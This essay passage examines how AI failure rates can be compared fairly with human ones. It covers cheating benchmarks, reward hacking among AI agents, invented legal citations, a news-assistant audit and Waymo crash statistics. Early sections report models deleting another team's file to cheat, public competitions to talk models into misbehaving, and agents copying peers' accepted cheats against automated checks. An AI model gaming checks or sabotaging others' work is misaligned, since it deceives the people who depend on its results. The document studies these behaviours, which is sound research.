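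Gray Swan tested only models, so the tracker can't show whether human engineers would do worse than 0.8% or better than 62.8%. A human version is more feasible here than with blackmail. Researchers could give working engineers the same tasks, tools and deadlines, without telling them the study was about cheating, and count how many deleted the other team's file. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop models from learning them, so it would have to run the study itself or share the items.

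A fair comparison would also have to judge people and models on their actions alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar measurement in which an automated monitor reads everything a model wrote and did, including its reasoning. The monitor may miss some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. A screen recording of a person would show the deletion but not the reasoning, so an engineer who knew the file was in use would look the same as one who hadn't checked.

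Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to talk models into misbehaving, which put the models under far more scrutiny than any person has faced. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About three quarters of the attackers never succeeded. The human agents in the die-roll study received each request once, from someone who couldn't rephrase it after a refusal. We don't know how many of the people who refused would have kept refusing through a thousand variations.

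### Why a human rate can't be borrowed

Hundreds of experiments have measured human dishonesty, but a rate taken from one of them may not be a fair comparison for a model's. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 of these experiments, which used four kinds of task. People reported die rolls, reported coin flips, said how many number puzzles they had solved, or sent another player information that could be false.

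Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar share of people lied about die rolls and about puzzles, but those who lied about die rolls exaggerated considerably more. How the two tasks rank therefore depends on whether a researcher counts liars or measures the size of their lies. They also found substantial evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. This makes published rates of human lying less trustworthy.

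Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, goes further and argues that even when studies all ask people to flip a coin in private and report the result, they differ too much to compare or combine meaningfully. If that is right, we can infer little from one coin-flip study's rate about the next coin-flip study, and even less about engineers with a full build cache.

In Köbis and colleagues' early experiments, human honesty rates varied widely with how people reported die rolls, even though the die and the pay stayed the same. When people reported their rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to give a simple program an exact rule for what to report, about 75% asked for honesty. About half asked for honesty when they chose example data to train the program. Only about 15% did when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

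Part of the last drop comes from the scoring, which counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even one notch away. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that between a third and a half of those who used the dial chose full cheating. People's honesty rate can look very high or very low, depending on which of these figures someone quotes.

Cheating also depends on other people. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions made by people working together, found more dishonesty when financial rewards were high, when no third party suffered, and in laboratory studies than in field studies. When groups interacted repeatedly, their members' behaviour was correlated.

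AI agents are also influenced by what their peers do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked on problems with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

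When agents were then given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent's cheating rate depends on what it has already seen, so a human comparison group would need to see the same record of colleagues' work before starting the task.

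## Invented citations and news errors: lists and audits without a human control group

In the die-roll study, the researchers knew how many requests to cheat each side had received. Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence about AI failures comes from lists of incidents, which leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. One of the best-known lists covers court filings. Language models can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false material. Since 2023, judges in many countries have caught lawyers and litigants citing cases that a model had made up.

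### How a court case gets on the list

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgment call. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

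An invented citation has to get through several steps to be counted:

1. Someone checks the citation.
2. They realise that the case doesn't exist.
3. A judge writes about it in a decision.
4. Charlotin finds the decision, or someone sends it in.

If each of the four steps happened half the time, the database would contain one in 16 of the invented citations. Nobody knows the real proportions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that we see only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

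Even lists of reported cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797. Lexis and Westlaw are legal research services that attach warnings to decisions containing suspect citations. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are on none of them, but they can't work out the overlap from the three totals alone.

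### Why the count rises and falls

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's American entries involving lawyers and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. The count may have risen because more lawyers used AI, more people checked citations, or the models made more errors per use. Charlotin also began collecting cases in 2025, so the database may be missing some earlier ones.

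The number of cases has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking their citations more often before filing, and judges may be writing less about the problem now that it is familiar.

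The latest quarters are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, at least 33 of these cases were decided before October, because only 117 came from the fourth quarter. Later additions could therefore shrink the decline.

To turn the count into a failure rate, we'd need to know how many filings people prepared with AI or, better, how many citations the AI supplied. If the number of bad filings doubled while the number of AI-assisted filings quadrupled, the rate would halve. We'd also need to know how many filings anyone had checked. A comparison with people would require equally thorough checks of filings prepared without AI.

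The lack of a denominator also makes it hard to compare groups of users. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list of confirmed and suspected British cases, 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't establish who makes more errors. Comparing the groups' error rates would require knowing how many filings each group made and how closely their opponents read them.

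The lists can't provide rates for particular models either, because the database records the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer had cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where they came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident, although its rules exclude cases of unknown origin. If people assume that AI produced every unexplained fake citation, some human errors will be counted as AI errors.

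### News reports as incident records

The AI Incident Database covers many kinds of harm and has looser entry rules. It includes alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is implicated, and no court has to confirm them. Its entries come from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases of this type over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harms.

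Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among American users who sought support. They found two entries for 2024, covering an estimated two harmful conversations, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from a few broad reports, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

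Three of the 12 entries described safety tests in which researchers tried to elicit harmful replies. Counting these alongside real conversations mixes failures that people searched for with failures that occurred in use.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, starting from a question like "Among these people in this situation, how many suffered this harm in this period?" They then compare the two trends to see whether harm per use is rising or falling. Their method can work with incomplete reporting if the share of incidents reported stays about the same. That assumption would be risky for court filings, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations. Most AI harms also have no official count to check against, unlike driverless-car crashes, which companies in the United States have to report.

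### Invented sources and misquoted ones

Scientific papers are easier to study because researchers can check every reference instead of waiting for someone to complain. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases of publications and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

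A real reference may go unmatched because the software misread its title or the databases don't cover the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references before language models became popular as a baseline. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute the excess over the baseline to AI but don't try to identify which references a model invented.

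By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three websites where researchers post papers before publication. It was 0.27% in a sample of published papers from PubMed Central. The rise was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the explanation.

This comes close to matched scrutiny, because papers from before and after the change went through the same checks. The earlier papers show that people rarely invented titles, since even the few unmatched references mostly had formatting problems or cited unindexed sources. But the later figures measure the combined output of people and AI, including references that no model supplied and excluding inventions that authors caught before posting. When researchers asked models directly for references in experiments from 2023 to 2025, the models hallucinated between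 19.9% and 91.4% of them.

Those high rates also depend on the models being asked for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that the models invented citations only when asked to cite. In 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request, they gave no formal citations. A fair human test would also ask people to supply references from memory, but few scholars would work that way.

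Zhao and colleagues also measured how often editors and reviewers caught hallucinated references. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, so a smaller share may go unnoticed. Still, the result shows that a count of detected cases may be a poor guide to the total.

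People are much more likely to cite a real source for something it doesn't support than to invent a source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations in medical papers and found that 16.9% were wrong, with about half of those errors serious. Any claim that AI misquotes its sources should therefore be compared with the human rate. The comparison matters less for invented sources, because the human rate is close to zero.

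Court databases mix fabricated citations with misrepresentations of real cases. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Lawyers overstated what precedents established long before language models existed, but a lawyer who does so without AI won't appear in the database. No one seems to have measured how often such errors occur in ordinary filings. Researchers could do so by checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after 2022.

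Tests of legal research tools measure errors as a share of all answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But the study didn't have lawyers answer the same questions, so we can't tell from it whether the tools did worse than the people who might use them.

### The broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

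The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC also started with a known number of answers. Their audit, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They put 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers on five criteria:

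- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations;
- whether the sources given supported the claims;
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact;
- whether it added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster; and
- whether it gave enough context.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

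The organisers chose questions much more fairly than people do when they build tests from known failures. They took the questions from real audience searches and favoured topics that many of the broadcasters had covered. They didn't consider difficulty or try to force mistakes, but they added an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most users wouldn't include.

The 45% figure counts answers that failed at least one of five criteria, which makes it higher than a figure for accuracy alone. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, while problems with sources affected 31%. An answer with correct facts but no sources could therefore count among the 45%.

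Gemini raised the average substantially. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

The journalists knew that an AI assistant had written each answer, but not which one. They also worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. The audit included no human-written answers, so it can't show how often journalists' own work would have failed. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make errors of the type it investigated, but adds that they have processes for correcting them.

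This was the second round of the research; the BBC ran the first alone. In a comparison limited to BBC data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a third round. The models behind the assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so the 45% figure applies only to the assistants as they were then.

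### Errors in newspapers

An often-cited error rate for human journalism comes from Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005). In a survey, Maier asked people who had been sources for local news and feature stories in 14 American newspapers to check the stories for mistakes, and they found errors in 61% of them.

Whether AI assistants do better or worse than newspapers depends on which of the audit's figures is compared with Maier's 61%. The assistants do 16 percentage points better if the figure is 45%, but 20 points worse if it is 81%, which covers issues of any size. The 81% figure is an equally good match because Maier's sources could report any error, however small.

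Neither subtraction is valid, because the studies also used different judges. Maier's sources had taken part in the events or knew the subject, so they could spot a wrong job title or an out-of-context quotation that an outside journalist would miss. They may also have objected to emphasis they disliked, and those with complaints may have been more likely to return the survey. The audit's journalists checked answers against published coverage, which may contain the errors Maier's sources noticed.

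They also judged different things. A newspaper story reports new information, often against a deadline, while an assistant usually summarises what others have reported. A longer story also has more places for an error. The assistants' most common failing was in linking claims to sources, which newspapers in 2005 weren't expected to do for every claim.

### Nature's blind test of two encyclopaedias

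In the same year, the journal *Nature* compared Wikipedia, which volunteers write, with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its journalists chose scientific topics that both covered and sent each pair of entries to an expert in the subject, without saying which entry came from where. Jim Giles reported the results in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), based on 42 usable reviews:

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
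|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Factual errors, omissions or misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per entry, excluding serious errors | 3.9 | 2.9 |

This design avoided most of the problems with subtracting Maier's figure from the audit's. The same reviewers checked both encyclopaedias on the same topics, using the same definition of an error. The entries were unlabelled, so a reviewer who distrusted Wikipedia couldn't easily mark it down.

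Britannica published a long rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed*, in 2006 and asked for a retraction. It objected that:

- some reviewers had received excerpts, or passages stitched together from several articles;
- some of the material came from Britannica publications other than the main encyclopaedia;
- *Nature* hadn't checked whether the reviewers' complaints were correct; and
- the headline finding, that Wikipedia came close to Britannica, obscured the fact that Wikipedia had about a third more errors.

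*Nature* refused to retract the article and replied that any reviewer mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias equally. For the comparison, that is a good answer to the third objection, but the individual counts could still be wrong. The reply doesn't answer the first objection, because blinding can't correct for material cut or rearranged on one side only. A reviewer who saw an excerpt might report an omission that the full article didn't have. If Britannica was right about this, its true lead was probably larger than the table shows. The fourth objection is also fair, since eight serious errors are too few to show that the two were equally reliable.

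### Applying the blind design to AI

The broadcasters could have used a similar design with little extra work. Reporters at each organisation would also answer the 30 questions, with a time limit and the same access to published coverage. An editor would give all the answers a common layout and remove obvious signs of their origin without changing the content. Journalists from another broadcaster would then assess the answers in random order, using the same five criteria, and guess at the end which a person had written. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

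The audit covered 23 sets of answers because the Finnish broadcaster assessed two languages. One human answer per question in each set would add 690 answers, a quarter as many as were planned for the four assistants. If the answers were independent, about 375 from humans and 375 from assistants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 45% and 35%. The actual comparison would need more because some questions are harder than others for everyone, but 690 human answers would be a reasonable start.

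Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for news questions. The nearest designs are in other fields, such as GDPval's blind grading of professional work. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) came closer to *Nature*'s test. An AI system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles about human genes that already had Wikipedia entries. Experts then checked individual statements from both sets against their cited sources, blind to which set each came from. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of statements in the AI articles and 24.9% of those in Wikipedia.

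The team was testing its own system, and the result covers one narrow subject. Wikipedia's articles about lesser-known genes may also have had few careful editors, so a specialist paid to write a new article might have done better than either Wikipedia or the system. But the judges applied the same rule to both without knowing the source, so the two percentages can be compared directly, unlike those from the audit and Maier's survey.

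## Driverless cars: matching the rules for what counts as a crash

Lists of invented citations depend on someone noticing a mistake and recording it. Driverless-car crashes are better documented, because companies in the United States must report them to the federal government. One company, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars have driven, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. But companies have to report far more than people do. Ignoring that difference could make Waymo's cars seem to crash more often than human drivers, when the best evidence shows the opposite.

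### Two sets of reporting rules

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order on crashes involving automated vehicles. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. At first the order covered any physical contact, however slight. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

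Data on human crashes usually come from police reports. In California and Texas, drivers generally have to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. In Arizona the threshold is $300. Many drivers don't report crashes above the threshold either, often to avoid higher insurance premiums. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites a 2010 NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. NHTSA later estimated that police never heard about more than half of all crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries.

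Driverless car companies have more reason than human drivers to report crashes, since breaking a federal reporting order could put their business at risk, and their cars' sensors detect contacts that a person might miss. Waymo's 2020 paper counted contacts at less than 2 miles per hour, and even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It warned readers not to compare these events with police-reported collisions.

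NHTSA raised the order's damage threshold in June 2025, which brought it closer to the rules for human drivers. But the change doesn't make people report more of their crashes, and a drop in company reports after that date could come from the new threshold rather than safer driving.

A smaller problem is the unit of counting. When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right human figure. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers.

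### How one study matched the rules

The most careful independent attempt to match the two sides comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They worked as follows:

1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. General Motors, for example, had reported the same crashes as Cruise, a driverless-car company it owned.
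2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under human control, or weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge.
3. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.
4. They counted the reportable crashes that involved driverless Waymos and divided by Waymo's mileage. No other company publishes enough mileage data for this.
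5. They calculated a human rate for the same urban areas and years from police reports and official traffic estimates. They left out freeways, because driverless Waymos didn't use them at the time.

In the third step, the researchers ignored the cost of damaged sensors, since a light bump can ruin expensive equipment that an ordinary car doesn't have. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers generally judged the crash unlikely to be reported to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each incident, and all three discussed those still in dispute.

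They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, so 22% of the incidents qualified. Of these 159, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
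| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo drove too few miles in Austin to show whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers. It had driven 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, the same number as Waymo. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

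Waymo and human drivers also divided their miles differently among the cities, but this hardly affects the result. Phoenix and San Francisco accounted for 89% of Waymo's miles but only 55% of the human miles. If people had divided their driving among the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.84, and Waymo's would have been 67% lower than that.

### What happens without the matching step

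Skipping the third step would mean comparing every driverless Waymo crash in the federal data with the human crashes in police reports. Teoh and colleagues report 372 driverless Waymo incidents, of which only 17% qualified. Counting them all would raise Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
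|---|---|---|---|
| All public-road crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row only illustrates the mistake, because it counts scratches for Waymo but not for human drivers. If half of human crashes go unreported, the full human rate would be about 8.1, slightly higher than Waymo's 7.4. Even the 8.1 may leave out many of the slight contacts that Waymo has to report.

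The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, they would have had to misjudge about 139 of the 308 incidents they marked "no", or 45%. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, but the federal reports allow a rough check because they also record whether the police were involved.

Police were involved in 16% of the "no" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 68% of the "yes" incidents. Teoh and colleagues say this suggests that they counted too many crashes, which would make their result conservative. But the percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages apply to driverless Waymos, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. Using 83 instead of 64 would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human rate.

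The researchers applied their "reasonable person" test only to driverless cars, since the human data already reflect what people reported. They could check the test by mixing in descriptions of human crashes, including some that the drivers never reported. If they judged most of the unreported crashes to be reportable, the test would be stricter than real drivers, and Waymo's advantage would be larger than 68%.

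### Differences that remain

Several other differences could push the result in either direction:

| Difference | Side it probably favours |
|---|---|
| Unreported human crashes | People, if the test is stricter than real drivers |
| Freeways | Neither, since both sides leave them out |
| More driving on slow streets | Waymo |
| More driving in dense districts | People |
| Cars with nobody inside | Waymo, for injuries |
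| Drunk and distracted drivers in the average | Waymo, if the standard is a careful driver |

Freeways accounted for 22% of the police-reported human crashes. Leaving both freeway crashes and freeway miles out of the human rate makes the comparison fairer, but the study can't show how well Waymo drives on freeways.

The remaining streets still differ between the Waymo and human data. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 48% happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Low-speed crashes do less damage, so fewer are worth reporting. But busy city districts tend to have more crashes per mile than the suburbs, and the human data cover both. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas, so the researchers couldn't correct for the difference.

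Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed (31 of 64) had nobody inside. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, which helps explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo had 21 injury crashes, and its rate was 75% lower. If the empty cars had also been as likely as the occupied ones to be in a crash with an injury, Waymo would have had about 29, and its rate would still have been 66% lower.

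The crash rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. A robotaxi may have to drive across town to collect a passenger, while a person driving to work covers only the miles of the trip. Waymo doesn't publish its empty mileage, but if half of its miles were empty, for example, it would have 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate per mile driven. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between passengers, so the adjustment matters most when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

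The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that using this average compares Waymo with how people actually drive rather than how well they could. The average is a reasonable standard for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is too lenient for a careful, sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive. In other research, Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate for such drivers.

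### Differences that survive several definitions

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) takes another approach to the problem of thresholds by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company, but it can't show whether driverless cars or people crash more often.

Jang compared 828 federally reported incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes in the company reports by type. Jang then applied two kinds of threshold. A crash met the first if it involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle, and the second if a reasonable person would have called the police. Each had stricter and looser versions, and Jang accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

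Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 23% to 46% of the human share. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also lower, at 19% to 56% of the human share. The single-vehicle finding is more secure because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which would hide the difference rather than create it. Jang couldn't measure how accurately the model classified turning crashes.

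Other apparent differences came from the tow records. Across all years of data, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle was towed in 159. This gap is odd because the driverless car was often standing still when the other vehicle hit it. Jang attributes it to companies towing a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed 10 times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times. The first definition alone would have suggested two weaknesses that the records don't support.

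Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Among crashes above the severity threshold, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. When only driverless cars with someone inside are counted, the 28% rises to 44%. Excluding empty cars therefore closes about 42% of the gap. This gap is in the share of crashes that injure someone, so the 42% can't be subtracted from the 81% difference in injury crashes per mile. Occupied cars may also take different routes at different times from empty ones, so some of the 42% may be due to those differences rather than the missing passengers.

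In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two counts are equal, since every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. A low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit anyone, or that they brake so abruptly that others keep hitting them. The IIHS data support the first explanation. Per mile, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven vehicles. The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from 13 crashes.

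Jang's model labeled 26.8% of incidents "yes" or "maybe" for being reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers on roughly the same set. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate. But both methods rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang found that for 46% of the crashes with a named police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model labeled the crash "no".

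### Waymo's own results

Waymo has published several comparisons of its own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Jang notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In September 2026, Waymo updated the figures with data through the end of June, covering 271 million miles in five areas.

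| Comparison | Waymo's miles | What it counts | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 80% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 81% lower |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
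| | | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% lower |
| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |

The later studies include many of the same miles as the earlier ones, so they aren't independent confirmations. But the researchers handled underreporting differently. The IIHS team removed minor incidents from the driverless side, while Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human side. Waymo assumes police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

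The airbag figure shows a large difference without such an adjustment. Whether an airbag went off is clear-cut, and a Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Waymo uses this to argue that empty cars can't explain most of its advantage, and the argument is strong. Human drivers probably fail to report some airbag crashes, which would make them look slightly safer than they are.

The adjustment for underreporting matters more when Waymo turns its rates into a number of people. In its September announcement, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It estimated this figure by subtracting its own 183 injury crashes from the roughly 1,024 expected at the adjusted human rate. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be about 510. Waymo calls its figure conservative because it assumes only one injured person per crash, but the estimate also depends on a national underreporting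 rate that may not hold in these cities.

The choice of human drivers can matter a lot, as in San Francisco, where the IIHS study found 1.27 injury crashes per million human miles and Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, applying Waymo's 32% adjustment to the IIHS figures makes the two benchmarks almost identical. In San Francisco, it raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.87, so Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high.

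The most likely reason is that the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark and would be 64% lower than the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo's method is better suited to a fleet that drives mostly in dense districts, but the IIHS method is simpler and doesn't depend on a model built by the company under study.

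### Insurance claims and ride-hail drivers

Comparing insurance claims avoids relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so the second comparison shows that older cars don't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

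Claims also have a reporting threshold, because someone has to think it worth demanding money. They also depend on who was to blame. A driver who runs into a Waymo from behind will usually have no claim against Waymo. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 Waymo crashes. We would therefore expect a larger reduction in liability claims than in crashes, so the 88% reduction in claims doesn't conflict with the 68% reduction in crashes.

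Another possible baseline is people who drive for a living in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared self-driving cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers and two outside estimates for ride-hail drivers. Test cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Driverless Waymos crashed less often than the human benchmark, but driverless Cruise cars crashed significantly more often.

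These were early results, from about a million Waymo miles and three quarters of a million Cruise miles. Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's higher crash rate is a good reason not to treat Waymo's results as evidence about driverless cars in general. Waymo says it can't use ride-hail drivers as a regular benchmark because no public source gives both their crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

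### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS findings and called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that a driverless service isn't safe just because it crashes less often than people do. Waymo replies that it uses the comparison to measure its effect on current road safety, and decides whether a new version is safe enough through a separate review before release. Both positions are reasonable, but Waymo conducts that review itself, whereas outsiders can check much of the crash comparison.

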